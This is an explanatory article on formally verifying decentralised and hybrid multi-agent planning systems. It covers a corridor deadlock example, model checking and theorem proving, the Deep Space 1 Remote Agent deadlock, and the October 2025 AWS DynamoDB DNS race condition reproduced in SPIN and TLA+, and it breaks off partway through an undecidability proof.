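# Formal verification of decentralised and hybrid multi-agent planning systems

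## Planning by several agents, and what it means to verify it

Multi-agent planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out courses of action for several robots or programs at once. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof, or an exhaustive search by computer, to establish that a system has a stated property. Even when several agents each make a correct plan, the plans can fail once the agents carry them out together. Checking each agent in isolation takes comparatively little work but misses these failures. Checking the combined plan against safety requirements can catch them, but it takes more work with every added agent and relies on assumptions of its own. Much of the field concerns the advantages and disadvantages of checking the combined plan rather than each agent separately.

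### Agents, plans and joint plans

An agent is a program or machine that chooses its own actions based on what it observes. A plan is a sequence or partial order of actions that an agent commits to in advance. In a partial order, only some pairs of actions have a fixed order. A joint plan consists of all the agents' plans, with the timing and order in which their actions may interleave. Timing and order matter because the same two plans can succeed or fail depending on which agent acts first.

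*Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* (Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues, 2017) bases its survey of the field on a formal model called MA-STRIPS. A state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, a set of facts it adds (add) and a set it deletes (del). An agent can execute the action in a state S if S contains all the preconditions, and the result is the state (S \ del) ∪ add. A planning task consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, an initial state and a common goal. A fact is private to an agent if only that agent's actions use or change it; otherwise it is public. Each agent plans from a local view, made up of its private facts and the public facts it can access. In the survey's example, one haulage firm carries raw material to a depot and another takes it on to a factory, and neither firm knows the other's roads.

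Under centralised planning, one planner works for all agents. Torreño and colleagues note that this avoids messages between planners and can use good existing single-agent software. In a 2015 competition, solvers that ran as one central process outperformed solvers spread over several machines. However, a single planner needs access to all the agents' information, which two rival haulage firms would be unlikely to accept. Decentralised planning gives each agent its own planner. Durfee gives other reasons for this in *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, including speed through parallel work and the overhead of sending all raw data to one site.

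Hybrid planning lies between the two, combining separate planners with a central step that merges, orders or approves their plans. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) describes a typical layout, in which client programs each plan for a group of agents and a server combines the results. Verification researchers often use "hybrid" for systems that mix discrete decisions with physical motion. Robots are usually such systems, and Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, name the mixture as one reason verification scales badly. From here on, "hybrid" refers only to the planning arrangement, and "continuous dynamics" refers to motion and time that vary smoothly.

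A central merging step suits loosely coupled agents, which plan mostly alone and affect one another only through a few shared resources or messages. According to *FMAP* (2015), merging may introduce exponentially many ordering constraints in tightly coupled tasks. Torreño and colleagues add that merging removes inconsistencies between finished plans but does not redesign them for goals that need more than one agent.

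### Two robots in one corridor

Robots A and B share a corridor of five cells in a row, wide enough for only one robot. A starts in cell 1 and must reach cell 5, and B starts in cell 5 and must reach cell 1. A's planner returns the moves 1→2→3→4→5, and B's planner returns the same path backwards. Each plan works if the other robot is absent. In MA-STRIPS, A's move from cell 2 to cell 3 has the precondition that cell 3 is free. Nothing in A's plan makes that fact false, but the fact is public, and B's plan makes it false when B enters cell 3.

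If both robots follow their plans blindly on a common clock, both enter cell 3 on their second step and collide. Suppose the builder therefore adds a rule that a robot moves only into an empty cell and otherwise waits, and suppose for simplicity that one robot moves at a time. An interleaving is one order in which the steps of the two plans can be combined. The difference b − a starts at 4 and every move reduces it by one, so after three moves the robots face each other in neighbouring cells, each waiting for the other to move. This is a deadlock, and all eight possible interleavings of the three moves lead to one.

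The example separates three kinds of property. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, so a finite run is enough to refute it. A liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Temporal logic can express all three. It is a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else holds. Below, G means "in every state from now on" and F means "now or in some later state".

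- Safety: G ¬(a = b). The robots never occupy the same cell.
- Liveness: F (a = 5) ∧ F (b = 1). Each robot eventually reaches its goal.
- Invariant: G (a < b). A always stands on the lower-numbered side of B.

The waiting rule makes the safety property true and the liveness property false. Both results follow from the invariant a < b, which holds at the start because 1 < 5. No permitted move can break it, since a robot advances one cell at a time and never into an occupied cell. The robots can therefore never share a cell, and A can never reach cell 5, because B would have to stand beyond the end of the corridor.

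Freedom from deadlock is a safety property, so a finite run that ends in a stuck state refutes it. Robots that move back and forth forever are harder to detect, because no finite part of their run proves that they will never arrive.

No reordering of these two plans can work, so a merging step that only adds ordering constraints has to reject the pair. If a passing bay is added beside cell 3 and B's planner routes B into it, two ordering constraints are enough: A enters cell 3 only once B is in the bay, and B leaves the bay only once A has reached cell 4. Checking each agent's original plan separately would have found nothing to repair.

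### How the possibilities multiply

The corridor example is small enough to work through by hand, but two plans of ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings, the number of ways to choose which ten of the twenty positions belong to the first agent. Three such plans have 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.55 trillion. Each test run covers one of these orders, and the tester usually can't control which.

A tool that stores states does much better, because many orders pass through the same joint state. If the state records only how far each agent has got, two ten-step plans have 11² = 121 joint states and three have 1,331. Each new agent still multiplies the count by eleven, so ten agents have about 26 billion joint states. Ten robots free to stand anywhere on 100 cells have up to 10²⁰ joint positions, and a program that visited a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years. This exponential growth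 is called state explosion. Faster computers only make it possible to check a few more agents, and for agents with partial views, some questions have no general algorithm.

### Four methods and what each takes as given

Model checking is an automatic search of all reachable states of a model for a violation of a property. Holzmann's *Using SPIN* presents SPIN, a widely used model checker, as a means of proving or disproving safety and liveness properties of concurrent processes. The user describes each process in a modelling language, and SPIN treats it as a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. SPIN then interleaves the steps of all the automata, building the combined system as the search proceeds. To test a temporal formula, it constructs another automaton that accepts exactly the runs violating the formula, and looks for a run that both this automaton and the system allow.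 If it finds one, it shows the user that run step by step; otherwise, the property holds. SPIN also saves work by skipping interleavings that differ only in ways irrelevant to the property. In the corridor example, it would have only ten states to visit. The method requires a model that is faithful to the real system and, for an exhaustive search, finite. Faithfulness is hard to guarantee when software has learned the model from data, since, as *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, the learned transitions can contain errors. Model checking nonetheless dominates in robotics, where Azaiez and colleagues counted it in 130 of 181 papers, against 24 for runtime verification and 18 for theorem proving.

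Theorem proving replaces the search with a deduction. The argument above that a < b always holds is a small example, which uses induction from the initial state over every permitted move. It doesn't depend on the corridor's length, so it also covers a corridor of a million cells, whereas a model checker would have to search each length separately. The hard part is finding an invariant strong enough to imply the property and simple enough to prove, which often takes a person. A program called a proof checker then confirms each step of the deduction. The result can be trusted only if the checker is sound and the axioms describe the robots correctly. Azaiez and colleagues observe that theorem proving has become more common in recent years and suspect that state explosion is one cause. Both model checking and theorem proving can also avoid the full joint state by verifying each part separately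 under stated assumptions about the others (assume-guarantee reasoning).

A runtime monitor is a program that watches execution and warns or intervenes when the agents are about to break a property. It needs a specification, reliable observations and enough time to act, but no search or model of the whole system. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* (2026) applies runtime monitoring to language-model agents. Its software checks individual messages as the agents exchange them, and gives up completeness to keep pace with a live system. In the corridor example, deadlock is unavoidable from the initial state, but a monitor that looks for stuck robots reports it only three moves later, when one of them has to back out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce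 safety, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons.

A plan check tests a proposed plan or joint plan against safety properties before the agents carry it out. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, which satisfies a property if the finite run it produces does. Even an "eventually" property can be tested, since the good event must occur before the plan ends. If a joint plan fixes the time of every action, it produces one run, and the check can take very little computation. Comparing the positions of every pair among ten robots at each of fifty steps takes 45 × 50 = 2,250 comparisons, and testing whether any pair tries to trade places adds as many again. The main attraction of checking a combined plan is that these numbers are so small compared with 10²⁰ positions. This reduction depends on assuming that the checker is correct and that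 the robots will keep to the plan and its timing. If a robot stops for a fallen box, the robots are then executing a joint plan that nobody has checked. If the plan leaves some of the order open, the check has to cover every interleaving that the plan permits, and much of the reduction is lost.

All four methods also take the specification as given. If a team had specified only G ¬(a = b), every method would have reported no violation for the deadlocked corridor. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of machine translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, had the right meaning.

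### From plan merging to a deadlock in space

Combining separately made plans grew out of cooperative distributed problem solving, the study of how agents that already want to cooperate can do so competently. In the basic cycle Durfee describes, agents divide a task, allocate the parts, solve them and combine the results. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, this can cut the solving time from exponential to logarithmic in the length of the solution. Durfee lists several conditions for a gain this large, including one that the corridor violates, that the solution to one part does not affect the others.

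An early system, Distributed NOAH (1979), let several planners resolve their conflicts among themselves. Torreño and colleagues report that it needed a lot of communication and handled lost messages poorly. Even a single planner for several robots faces a related problem. *Synchronization of Multi-Agent Plans* pointed out that telling each robot what to do is not enough, because something must also keep their actions in sequence. Stuart (1985), in *Synchronization Of Multiagent Plans Using A Temporal Logic Theorem Prover*, followed a suggestion by Georgeff and added synchronising steps that resolved conflicts while restricting the agents as little as possible. Researchers were thus already combining plan merging with formal verification by the mid-1980s. By 1999 the planner DSIPE had its agents plan separately and one of them merge the plans, which makes it hybrid in the sense used here.

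In May of that year NASA handed control of its probe Deep Space 1 to the Remote Agent, software that made plans on board, carried them out and diagnosed faults. The Remote Agent was a single controller, but its Executive, the component that carried out the plans, ran many tasks concurrently, and such tasks can interfere with one another much as separate agents can. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the experiment, which began on 17 May. Around seven the next morning it became apparent that the software had not switched off the ion engine as expected. Two threads, parts of the program that run at the same time, were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. By then the experiment had met about 70 per cent of its objectives. The same race between the threads had ended harmlessly thousands of times on the ground. The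 team wrote a patch, but the mission declined to send it, citing too little testing, and judged a recurrence very unlikely. A new six-hour scenario that Friday met the remaining objectives with the faulty code still on board.

NASA researchers had found an error of the same pattern two years earlier. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they applied SPIN in April and May 1997 to the part of the Executive that managed locks. A task that needed the camera on, for instance, would lock that condition so that no other task could switch the camera off. The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks, and the verification took about one week. The searches typically covered 3,000 to 200,000 states, and each ran for 20 seconds or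 less.

They checked two properties. The first required every task to release its locks before it ended. The second, G (property_broken → F tasks_informed), required that whenever a locked condition fails, the tasks that depend on it are eventually notified and stop. The attempt exposed five errors. One broke the lock-release property, three broke the notification property, and the last only made the program repeat some work.

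One of the notification errors involved a background process that compared the locks with the actual state of the spacecraft. When it had finished, it checked a counter for new events and, if there were none, slept until the next one. It missed any event that arrived between the check and the sleep. The researchers proposed putting the check and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt. The flight deadlock occurred because another part of the Executive also lacked a critical section. The consequence was worse there because the task that should have sent the next event was itself waiting for a signal from the sleeping task.

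Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 work did not prevent this. It was meant to evaluate the technology, not to validate the Remote Agent, and the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The errors that SPIN found were all real, but finding none would have been only limited evidence that the program was correct, since nobody had proved that the simplified model preserved the original program's errors.

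After the flight, the researchers took the source code without knowing where the fault was. They selected about 700 suspicious lines on a Friday and by Sunday morning had a model that reproduced the deadlock. This was easier than preventing the fault, because they knew that it existed and that it involved communication between a planning process and the Executive, and some recognised the pattern from 1997. The result still shows that an exhaustive search can find an interleaving that thousands of runs had missed.

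Researchers soon extended the technique from the threads of one controller to several agents. *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams* (Fisher, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) describes tools that translate agent programs into the input languages of model checkers, so that a property can refer to the whole team as well as to each member. In the paper's example, an astronaut on Mars interrupts a robot's photography plan to ask for a picture elsewhere. The properties to check include whether the robot switches tasks at once, whether it resumes the original plan when told to, and whether all the pictures are eventually taken.

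## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a race condition disrupted a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and software over the internet. A race condition is a fault that appears only when programs running at the same time take their steps in an unlucky order. Like the deadlock on Deep Space 1, which was also a race condition, the AWS fault had gone unnoticed in working software. Separate programs caused the damage by carrying out correct plans in the wrong order.

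### One planner and three enactors

The fault was in the automation around DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numeric address. The addresses lead to load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. A service of this size keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and software updates them as machines fail or are added.

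AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two parts of this software. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically issues a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use for each endpoint (a name that clients look up) and the weight to give each balancer. The DNS Enactor applies the plan by changing records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three enactors run independently in three Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

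A DNS plan specifies only a desired state, and each enactor supplies the sequence of actions to reach it. The enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one last applied, writes the plan to one endpoint after another, and then deletes plans that are much older. The enactors are agents in a modest sense, since each uses what it observes to decide when to write, when to retry and what to delete. Their joint plan consists of the three sequences and every order in which their steps may interleave.

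A single enactor working alone can't delete the active plan. When it applies a plan p, it makes p active and then deletes only plans much older than p. This protects the active plan as long as p is still active when the clean-up runs, which is always true with one enactor. With three, another enactor can replace p before the clean-up, and checking each enactor in isolation would never reveal this.

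### How the record became empty

AWS describes the following sequence, in which two of the three enactors matter. Call them the slow enactor and the fast enactor.

1. The slow enactor takes up a plan and checks, once, that it is newer than the plan last applied. The check passes.
2. The slow enactor has to retry its update on several endpoints and falls far behind. Meanwhile the planner issues many newer plans.
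3. The fast enactor takes one of the newest plans and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
4. The fast enactor starts its clean-up, which looks for plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. The slow enactor reaches DynamoDB's regional endpoint and writes its old plan over the new one. It doesn't repeat the check, which by now would fail.
6. The clean-up deletes the old plan, although that plan is now in force. The regional endpoint loses all its addresses.

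The flaw in step 5 is a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, in which a program tests a condition and acts on the result after the condition may have changed. Language-model agents that read shared memory and act on it later can make the same mistake.

From then on, a lookup of DynamoDB's name returned no addresses. Deleting the active plan had left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped all three enactors from applying any later plan, so engineers had to restore the records by hand.

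### The damage

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. According to AWS, engineers had traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records by 12:38 am and restored them by 2:25 am. Customers were able to reconnect over the next 15 minutes as outdated records expired from caches.

Much of the disruption came after DynamoDB recovered. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each of its physical servers and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had lapsed during the night, and EC2's management software now tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 am they limited incoming work and restarted machines selectively, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease. A backlog of network settings then left new virtual machines without working connections. Automatic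 health checks brought some of these machines into service too early, alternately passed and failed them, and removed healthy capacity along with the unhealthy. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 pm, about fourteen and a half hours after it began, although some clusters of its data warehouse, Redshift, stayed unavailable until the following morning.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that users sent the tracking site DownDetector more than 11 million complaints about over 2,500 companies, including Snapchat, Robinhood and McDonald's. Ookla later counted more than 17 million and ranked the outage as the most disruptive of the year, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025). Cost estimates are rough. The monitoring and insurance firm Parametrix put US companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates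 AWS Outage Costs* (2025). CyberCube's preliminary range for insured losses worldwide, in Carrier Management (2025), was $38 million to $581 million. The outage affected so many companies partly because so many organisations use this one region, in northern Virginia. Doug Madory of the network-analysis firm Kentik told Riddle and O'Brien (2025), in *‘The reality is it’s all very concentrated’*, that the region handles orders of magnitude more data than AWS's nearest other hub, in Ohio.

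### The race in SPIN

Ten days after the outage, Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, rebuilt the race in SPIN, the model checker that NASA's researchers had applied to the Remote Agent. Younas had no access to AWS's internal design, so the model is a simplification based on the published summary. It has one planner, which sends numbered plans through a channel to two enactors. When an enactor takes a plan, it copies the number of the active plan into a local variable. It applies the new plan if it is newer than the one recorded in this copy, and then deletes much older plans. The race is possible because the copy can go out of date.

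Younas first required that DNS must keep working even when an older plan has replaced a newer one:

G ((initialized ∧ highest_plan_applied > current_plan ∧ current_plan > 0) → dns_valid)

SPIN had stored 23,201 states when it reported a violation. On rereading AWS's summary, Younas added a more direct invariant, that no enactor ever deletes the active plan:

G (current_plan > 0 → ¬plan_deleted[current_plan])

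The number 0 means that no plan is active yet. This version produced essentially the same counterexample, which runs as follows.

| Step | What happens | Highest plan applied | Active plan | Deleted plans | Is the active plan intact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow enactor takes plan 3; its check passes | 2 or lower | 2 or lower | none | yes |
| 2 | Fast enactor applies plan 4 | 4 | 4 | none | yes |
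| 3 | Fast enactor's clean-up deletes plans 1 and 2 and skips 3 as too recent | 4 | 4 | 1, 2 | yes |
| 4 | Slow enactor applies plan 3, relying on its old check | 4 | 3 | 1, 2 | yes |
| 5 | Fast enactor resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3 | 4 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | no |

Each action in the table is allowed given what the enactor taking it has observed. The invariant fails because it depends on which plan is active and which plans still exist, and different enactors change these two facts. Stress testing could in principle have produced the same sequence, but Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, later said that a unit test might run a million times without doing so.

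### One step or three

Murat Demirbas continued the experiment in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*. TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of variables and the steps that may change them, and it has its own model checkers. Demirbas asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+ and found that the race did not occur in the translation, which treated everything an enactor does with a plan as one indivisible step, so no other enactor could act partway through. The race reappeared when Demirbas split the work into three steps (receive a plan, apply it, clean up).

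Suppose the slow enactor has an old plan and the fast enactor has one so much newer that its clean-up would delete the old one. As in both models, an enactor skips a plan that no longer exists. If each enactor's work is a single step, neither of the two possible orders breaks the invariant. If the slow enactor goes first, its plan becomes active, but the fast enactor replaces it before deleting it, so the deletion does no harm. If the fast enactor goes first, it deletes the old plan, and the slow enactor then skips it.

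Each enactor's work can be divided into three steps, check, apply and clean up. The six steps have 20 possible orders, and four of them break the invariant. In all four, the slow enactor checks, the fast enactor applies, the slow enactor applies, and the fast enactor cleans up, in that order. The fast enactor's check can come before or after the slow enactor's check, and the slow enactor's clean-up can come before or after the fast enactor's clean-up, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 orders. The race therefore needs a gap between checking and applying in the slow enactor and a gap between applying and cleaning up in the fast one, so a model that treats either pair of steps as a single atomic step will pass verification.

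Demirbas's trace also shows why the clean-up first skips plan 3 as too recent and later deletes it, which Younas's summary of the run leaves unexplained. In the TLA+ version, the fast enactor completes one clean-up, then takes and applies a still newer plan. Only then does the slow enactor write its old plan, which has passed the age limit by the next clean-up.

The modeller must choose the size of a step. SPIN's input language treats each statement as a separate step unless the user groups several together, whereas in TLA+ the user decides from the start what counts as one step. Larger steps limit state explosion. Three enactors have 2³ = 8 joint positions if each takes one step, and 4³ = 64 if each takes three. However, the model can safely treat work as one step only if something in the real system stops other processes from acting during it. A single Route 53 transaction meets this condition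 because it takes effect completely or not at all, but an enactor's pass over all its endpoints does not. According to Demirbas, designers split such work deliberately so that slow operations don't hold up everything else.

### What AWS's engineers reported later

Howard spoke about the DNS system at AWS's re:Invent conference later in 2025. Kazuya published an automatically generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The transcript contains much that the written summary leaves out, including a lock.

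All three enactors do the same work, and AWS added the lock so that its engineers could reason about one writer at a time. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but a system that may have to help DynamoDB recover can't depend on it. The lock is therefore a DNS text record containing an expiry time and the name of the enactor holding it. Every batch of changes first deletes this record, specifying the exact contents the enactor expects, and then recreates it. If another enactor has since taken the lock, the deletion fails and Route 53 rejects the whole batch.

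Each endpoint has its own lock, and an enactor that fails to get it waits before trying again. Normally the failures are spread evenly over the three enactors. That night one enactor failed several times in a row, and each wait put it further behind the stream of new plans. When it finally got the lock, it could write its plan, however old, because the lock does not check a plan's age. Howard said that the locking itself was not the problem, and by his account it worked as AWS had designed it, keeping two enactors from writing to an endpoint at once. A proof that only one enactor writes to an endpoint at a time would have succeeded even though the race remained.

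Neither outside model contains a lock. Both let an enactor pause for any length of time between steps, so they include the long wait but don't explain its cause. This simplification helped find the fault. AWS's engineers had considered the case of an older plan replacing a newer one and judged it harmless, but they hadn't imagined a plan that old. A model without clocks allows delays of any length, so the search covers this case even if nobody has thought of it.

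Some of the other differences between the models and the real system could have hidden an error. Both models pass each plan to a single enactor through a queue, while the real enactors all work towards the same latest plan. Both have one active plan, while the real system has one for every endpoint. Both have two enactors, while Howard's illustration has three. One has installed plan 145 and is about to clean up, another is installing plan 146, and the third is still working on a much older plan. Two enactors are enough to produce the failure, but if the search had found nothing with two, the system could still have had a fault that needs three.

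The models differ most from the real system in what happens after the deletion. In Younas's code, applying a plan sets dns_valid back to true, so the modelled system recovers as soon as another plan arrives, but the real system could not. AWS kept a rollback record that pointed to the most recently active plan, so that operators could return to it quickly, and every update changed this record and the main one in the same transaction. After the deletion the rollback record had nothing to point to, which the code couldn't handle, so no enactor could make progress. Without this second fault, Howard said in Kazuya's transcript, the enactors would have installed a new plan and AWS would have recovered very quickly. The invariant accounts for the empty record, but to account for the two and a half hours that followed, a model would need the rollback record and a liveness property such as G (record_empty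 → F record_restored).

Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog that reviewed the talk, observes that AWS had introduced the multiple enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record to make the system more reliable. Each mechanism is a sensible way to handle a particular kind of failure, but the outage happened only because they interacted.

AWS built its own TLA+ model after the event, with help from its AI assistant, Amazon Q. The original design turned out to be correct, but small code changes over the years had departed from it and introduced the race. As Surfing Complexity points out, a model made at design time would have missed the fault because it didn't exist yet. Howard's team then had Amazon Q compare the model with the code running on the day of the outage. Some of the discrepancies were deliberate simplifications, such as a fixed queue of plans instead of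 an endless supply, and others were the changes that had led to the race. Engineers still had to judge which were which. If AI systems make this comparison easy enough to repeat after every change, they will greatly reduce one of the oldest weaknesses of model checking, which is that the model and the program diverge over time.

### The objection from hindsight

Younas acknowledges that the experiment benefits from hindsight. Anyone who has read that the clean-up deleted the active plan can write an invariant that forbids it. Before the outage, engineers would have had to think of that condition among all the others a cloud service should satisfy, and to check it in this particular software.

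The objection has some force against Younas's first invariant, which mentions an older plan replacing a newer one and so already describes half of the accident. It has much less force against the second, "Never delete the active plan", which doesn't mention a delay, a stale check or a rival enactor. Any program that cleans up must avoid removing what is still in use, so a reviewer could have written this invariant on learning that the system had a clean-up step. Nobody had seen how the rule could be broken, and the search showed how. The Remote Agent is better evidence, because Havelund and colleagues chose their properties before they knew of any errors.

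Hindsight matters more for the choice of what to model and in how much detail. Markus, a contributor to a TLA+ mailing list, noted in a discussion of the outage that AWS was already using TLA+ for DynamoDB's core replication protocol, which keeps copies of the data consistent. AWS had no such model of the DNS automation. The role of hindsight is even clearer in the choice of step size. Demirbas knew that a race existed, so a translation without one had to be wrong, but before October 2025 the same result would have seemed reassuring.

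A model can still be worth making after an outage. Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2023), in *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+*, studied a 28-day outage at Microsoft Azure in which one service wrote data that a second service was supposed to use but couldn't find. According to the incident report, the main factor was a reduction in delay between the two. Microsoft's engineers undid the performance improvements responsible and began a redesign that would take several years. Starting from an existing model of the database, Hackett and colleagues recreated the failure in about one person-day. The services weren't sharing a session token, a marker that specifies how recent a copy of the data the reader needs. Once the model passed the token along with the request, the checker found no more counterexamples, which suggests that changing a few lines might have been enough.

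### Three possible repairs

Younas repairs the SPIN model by making the problematic statements indivisible, so that no other process can run between them and cause the race. This takes one keyword in the model, but in production an enactor would have to lock all the endpoints against other enactors from its first check to the end of its clean-up. AWS had considered locks that span several endpoints and rejected them as too complex. If an enactor crashed while holding such a lock, updates to every endpoint would also have to wait until the lock expired.

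A simpler repair is to repeat the check at the moment of writing. The new check and the write must form one step, since otherwise the gap between them only becomes shorter. By Howard's description, the existing locks would provide most of what this needs. An enactor that holds an endpoint's lock could read the active plan's number, compare it with its own and then write, because Route 53 would reject the batch if another enactor had taken the lock in between. The active plan's number at each endpoint could then never go down. An enactor cleans up only after it has applied its plan p everywhere, so every endpoint would be at p or later. Since the clean-up deletes only plans older than p, it could no longer delete an active plan, however late any enactor runs. Delivery-drone operators similarly use version numbers to ensure that a planner has seen the latest plans. The drawback for AWS is that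 an operator who wanted to roll back to an old plan would have to reissue it under a new number.

The remaining option is to let old plans overwrite new ones but prevent the clean-up from deleting the active plan. Requests might then go to an out-of-date set of load balancers until the next plan arrived, which the system could probably tolerate for a short time. This repair can fail in the same way as the original code if the clean-up tests whether plan 3 is active and deletes it in a later step, because the slow enactor can activate plan 3 in between. Verification would miss this fault if the model combined the test and the deletion into one step.

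There is a good case for using both the guard on deletion and the repeated check. Only the guard protects the active plan if some other fault makes an old plan active, and only the repeated check keeps traffic on current plans. After the outage, AWS switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide, and promised to fix the race and add protections against applying incorrect plans. Its engineers had validated a fix by 22 October, partly by repeating the comparison between model and code, and had it running in every region by 28 October. Neither the repeated check nor the guard would fix the rollback code, which would still leave the enactors stuck if a record became empty for some other reason.

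## What can and cannot be computed about agents with partial views

SPIN found the race in a model of the AWS enactors. Yet according to several well-known theorems, no algorithm can verify agents that have partial views and remember what they have seen. Both statements are true, because "verify" can refer to three different questions:

- Do these agents, whose programs already exist, satisfy a property?
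- Could a group of agents force an outcome if it chose its actions well?
- Can a computer write programs for the agents that are certain to satisfy a property?

A question is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in finite time. Checking existing programs is decidable for agents with finitely many states, although it can take impractically long. The other two questions are undecidable in general when agents have different partial views and unlimited memory.

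### Agents whose programs already exist

If each agent has finitely many internal states and a program that determines its next action from its state and latest observation, partial views cause no special difficulty for verification. In a system of robots, the verifier uses the joint state, which includes every robot's position and memory, even though an individual robot may not have this information about the others. There are finitely many joint states, so an exhaustive search eventually ends.

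According to Dantas and colleagues, checking a team of agents against a specification in a branching-time temporal logic is PSPACE-complete in the size of the agents' descriptions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

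Twenty robots on 100 cells have up to 10⁴⁰ joint positions, but writing down one of them takes only 140 bits, seven for each robot. In principle, an algorithm can decide whether a bad state is reachable while keeping only a few hundred joint states in memory, if it revisits the same states an astronomical number of times. Practical model checkers instead store the states they have visited, which saves time but can exhaust the memory.

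Verifying a team of agents is hard because even simple agents can together behave like a computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a finite program and a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. If each of 20 agents holds one cell and neighbours pass the head to each other, the team can carry out any computation that fits on 20 cells. Checking whether an agent ever enters the state "halted" then means checking whether the computation stops. A general shortcut for verifying teams would therefore also be a shortcut for deciding whether any computation with limited memory stops.

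### Whether a group of agents can force an outcome

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a temporal logic with an extra operator for what groups of agents can achieve. In the corridor with a passing bay, the following formula is true:

⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (a = 5 ∧ b = 1)

The formula means that robots A and B have a joint strategy that is certain to bring both to their goals. It is false without the bay. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F (a = 5) is false in either corridor, because A has to succeed whatever B does, and B might never leave cell 5. In *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) describe a strategy as a conditional plan that specifies what an agent does in every possible situation. An ATL formula is therefore a claim that a good plan exists, and most algorithms check it by trying to build one.

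If every agent can see the whole state, checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the size of the game structure, a graph that lists every joint state and the result of every joint action. This structure grows exponentially as agents are added. If each of 20 robots can move in four directions or wait, a single joint state has up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint actions. Dantas and colleagues list this case as polynomial in the number of agents too, which is true only if the game structure already exists. A richer logic, ATL*, lets the user combine temporal operators freely, for example to require that each robot returns to its charger again and again. Checking an ATL* formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

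An agent with a partial view must choose the same action in situations that look the same to it, so what it can achieve depends on whether it has a memory. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to leave its ship, photograph a rock and return. A rover without memory always does the same thing beside the rock, so it either keeps taking photographs or drives back without one. A rover with memory can take the photograph, remember having done so, and drive back.

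Without memory, each agent has only finitely many strategies, so the problem is decidable because a computer can in principle try them all. It is still hard, and Jamroga and Kurpiewski note that the number of strategies usually exceeds the number of states by orders of magnitude. With perfect recall, where agents remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable. Researchers had long cited a personal communication for this result before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. Their construction needs only three agents and the formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok, which means that agents 1 and 2 can keep the system out of an error state forever. Since this is a safety property, the problem remains undecidable even if specifications are limited to safety.

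### Writing programs for agents that cannot see the same things

The reason for undecidability is easiest to see in synthesis, the problem of constructing agents. Alonzo Church posed it in 1957 for a single program that must satisfy a specification whatever inputs it receives, and Büchi and Landweber solved that version in 1969. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) considered several programs with given connections between them, and asked whether finite-state programs exist that together satisfy a temporal specification for all inputs. They proved that this is undecidable even for two programs, if each receives its own input and neither can communicate with the other.

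The proof depends on the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it eventually stops. *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) converts any machine M into a specification that two agents can satisfy exactly when M stops. An algorithm for synthesis would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

Agents A and B are in separate rooms. Each has a start signal that the other can't see. After its signal, an agent must recite the configurations of M in order, symbol by symbol. A configuration is M's tape contents, head position and internal state at one moment.

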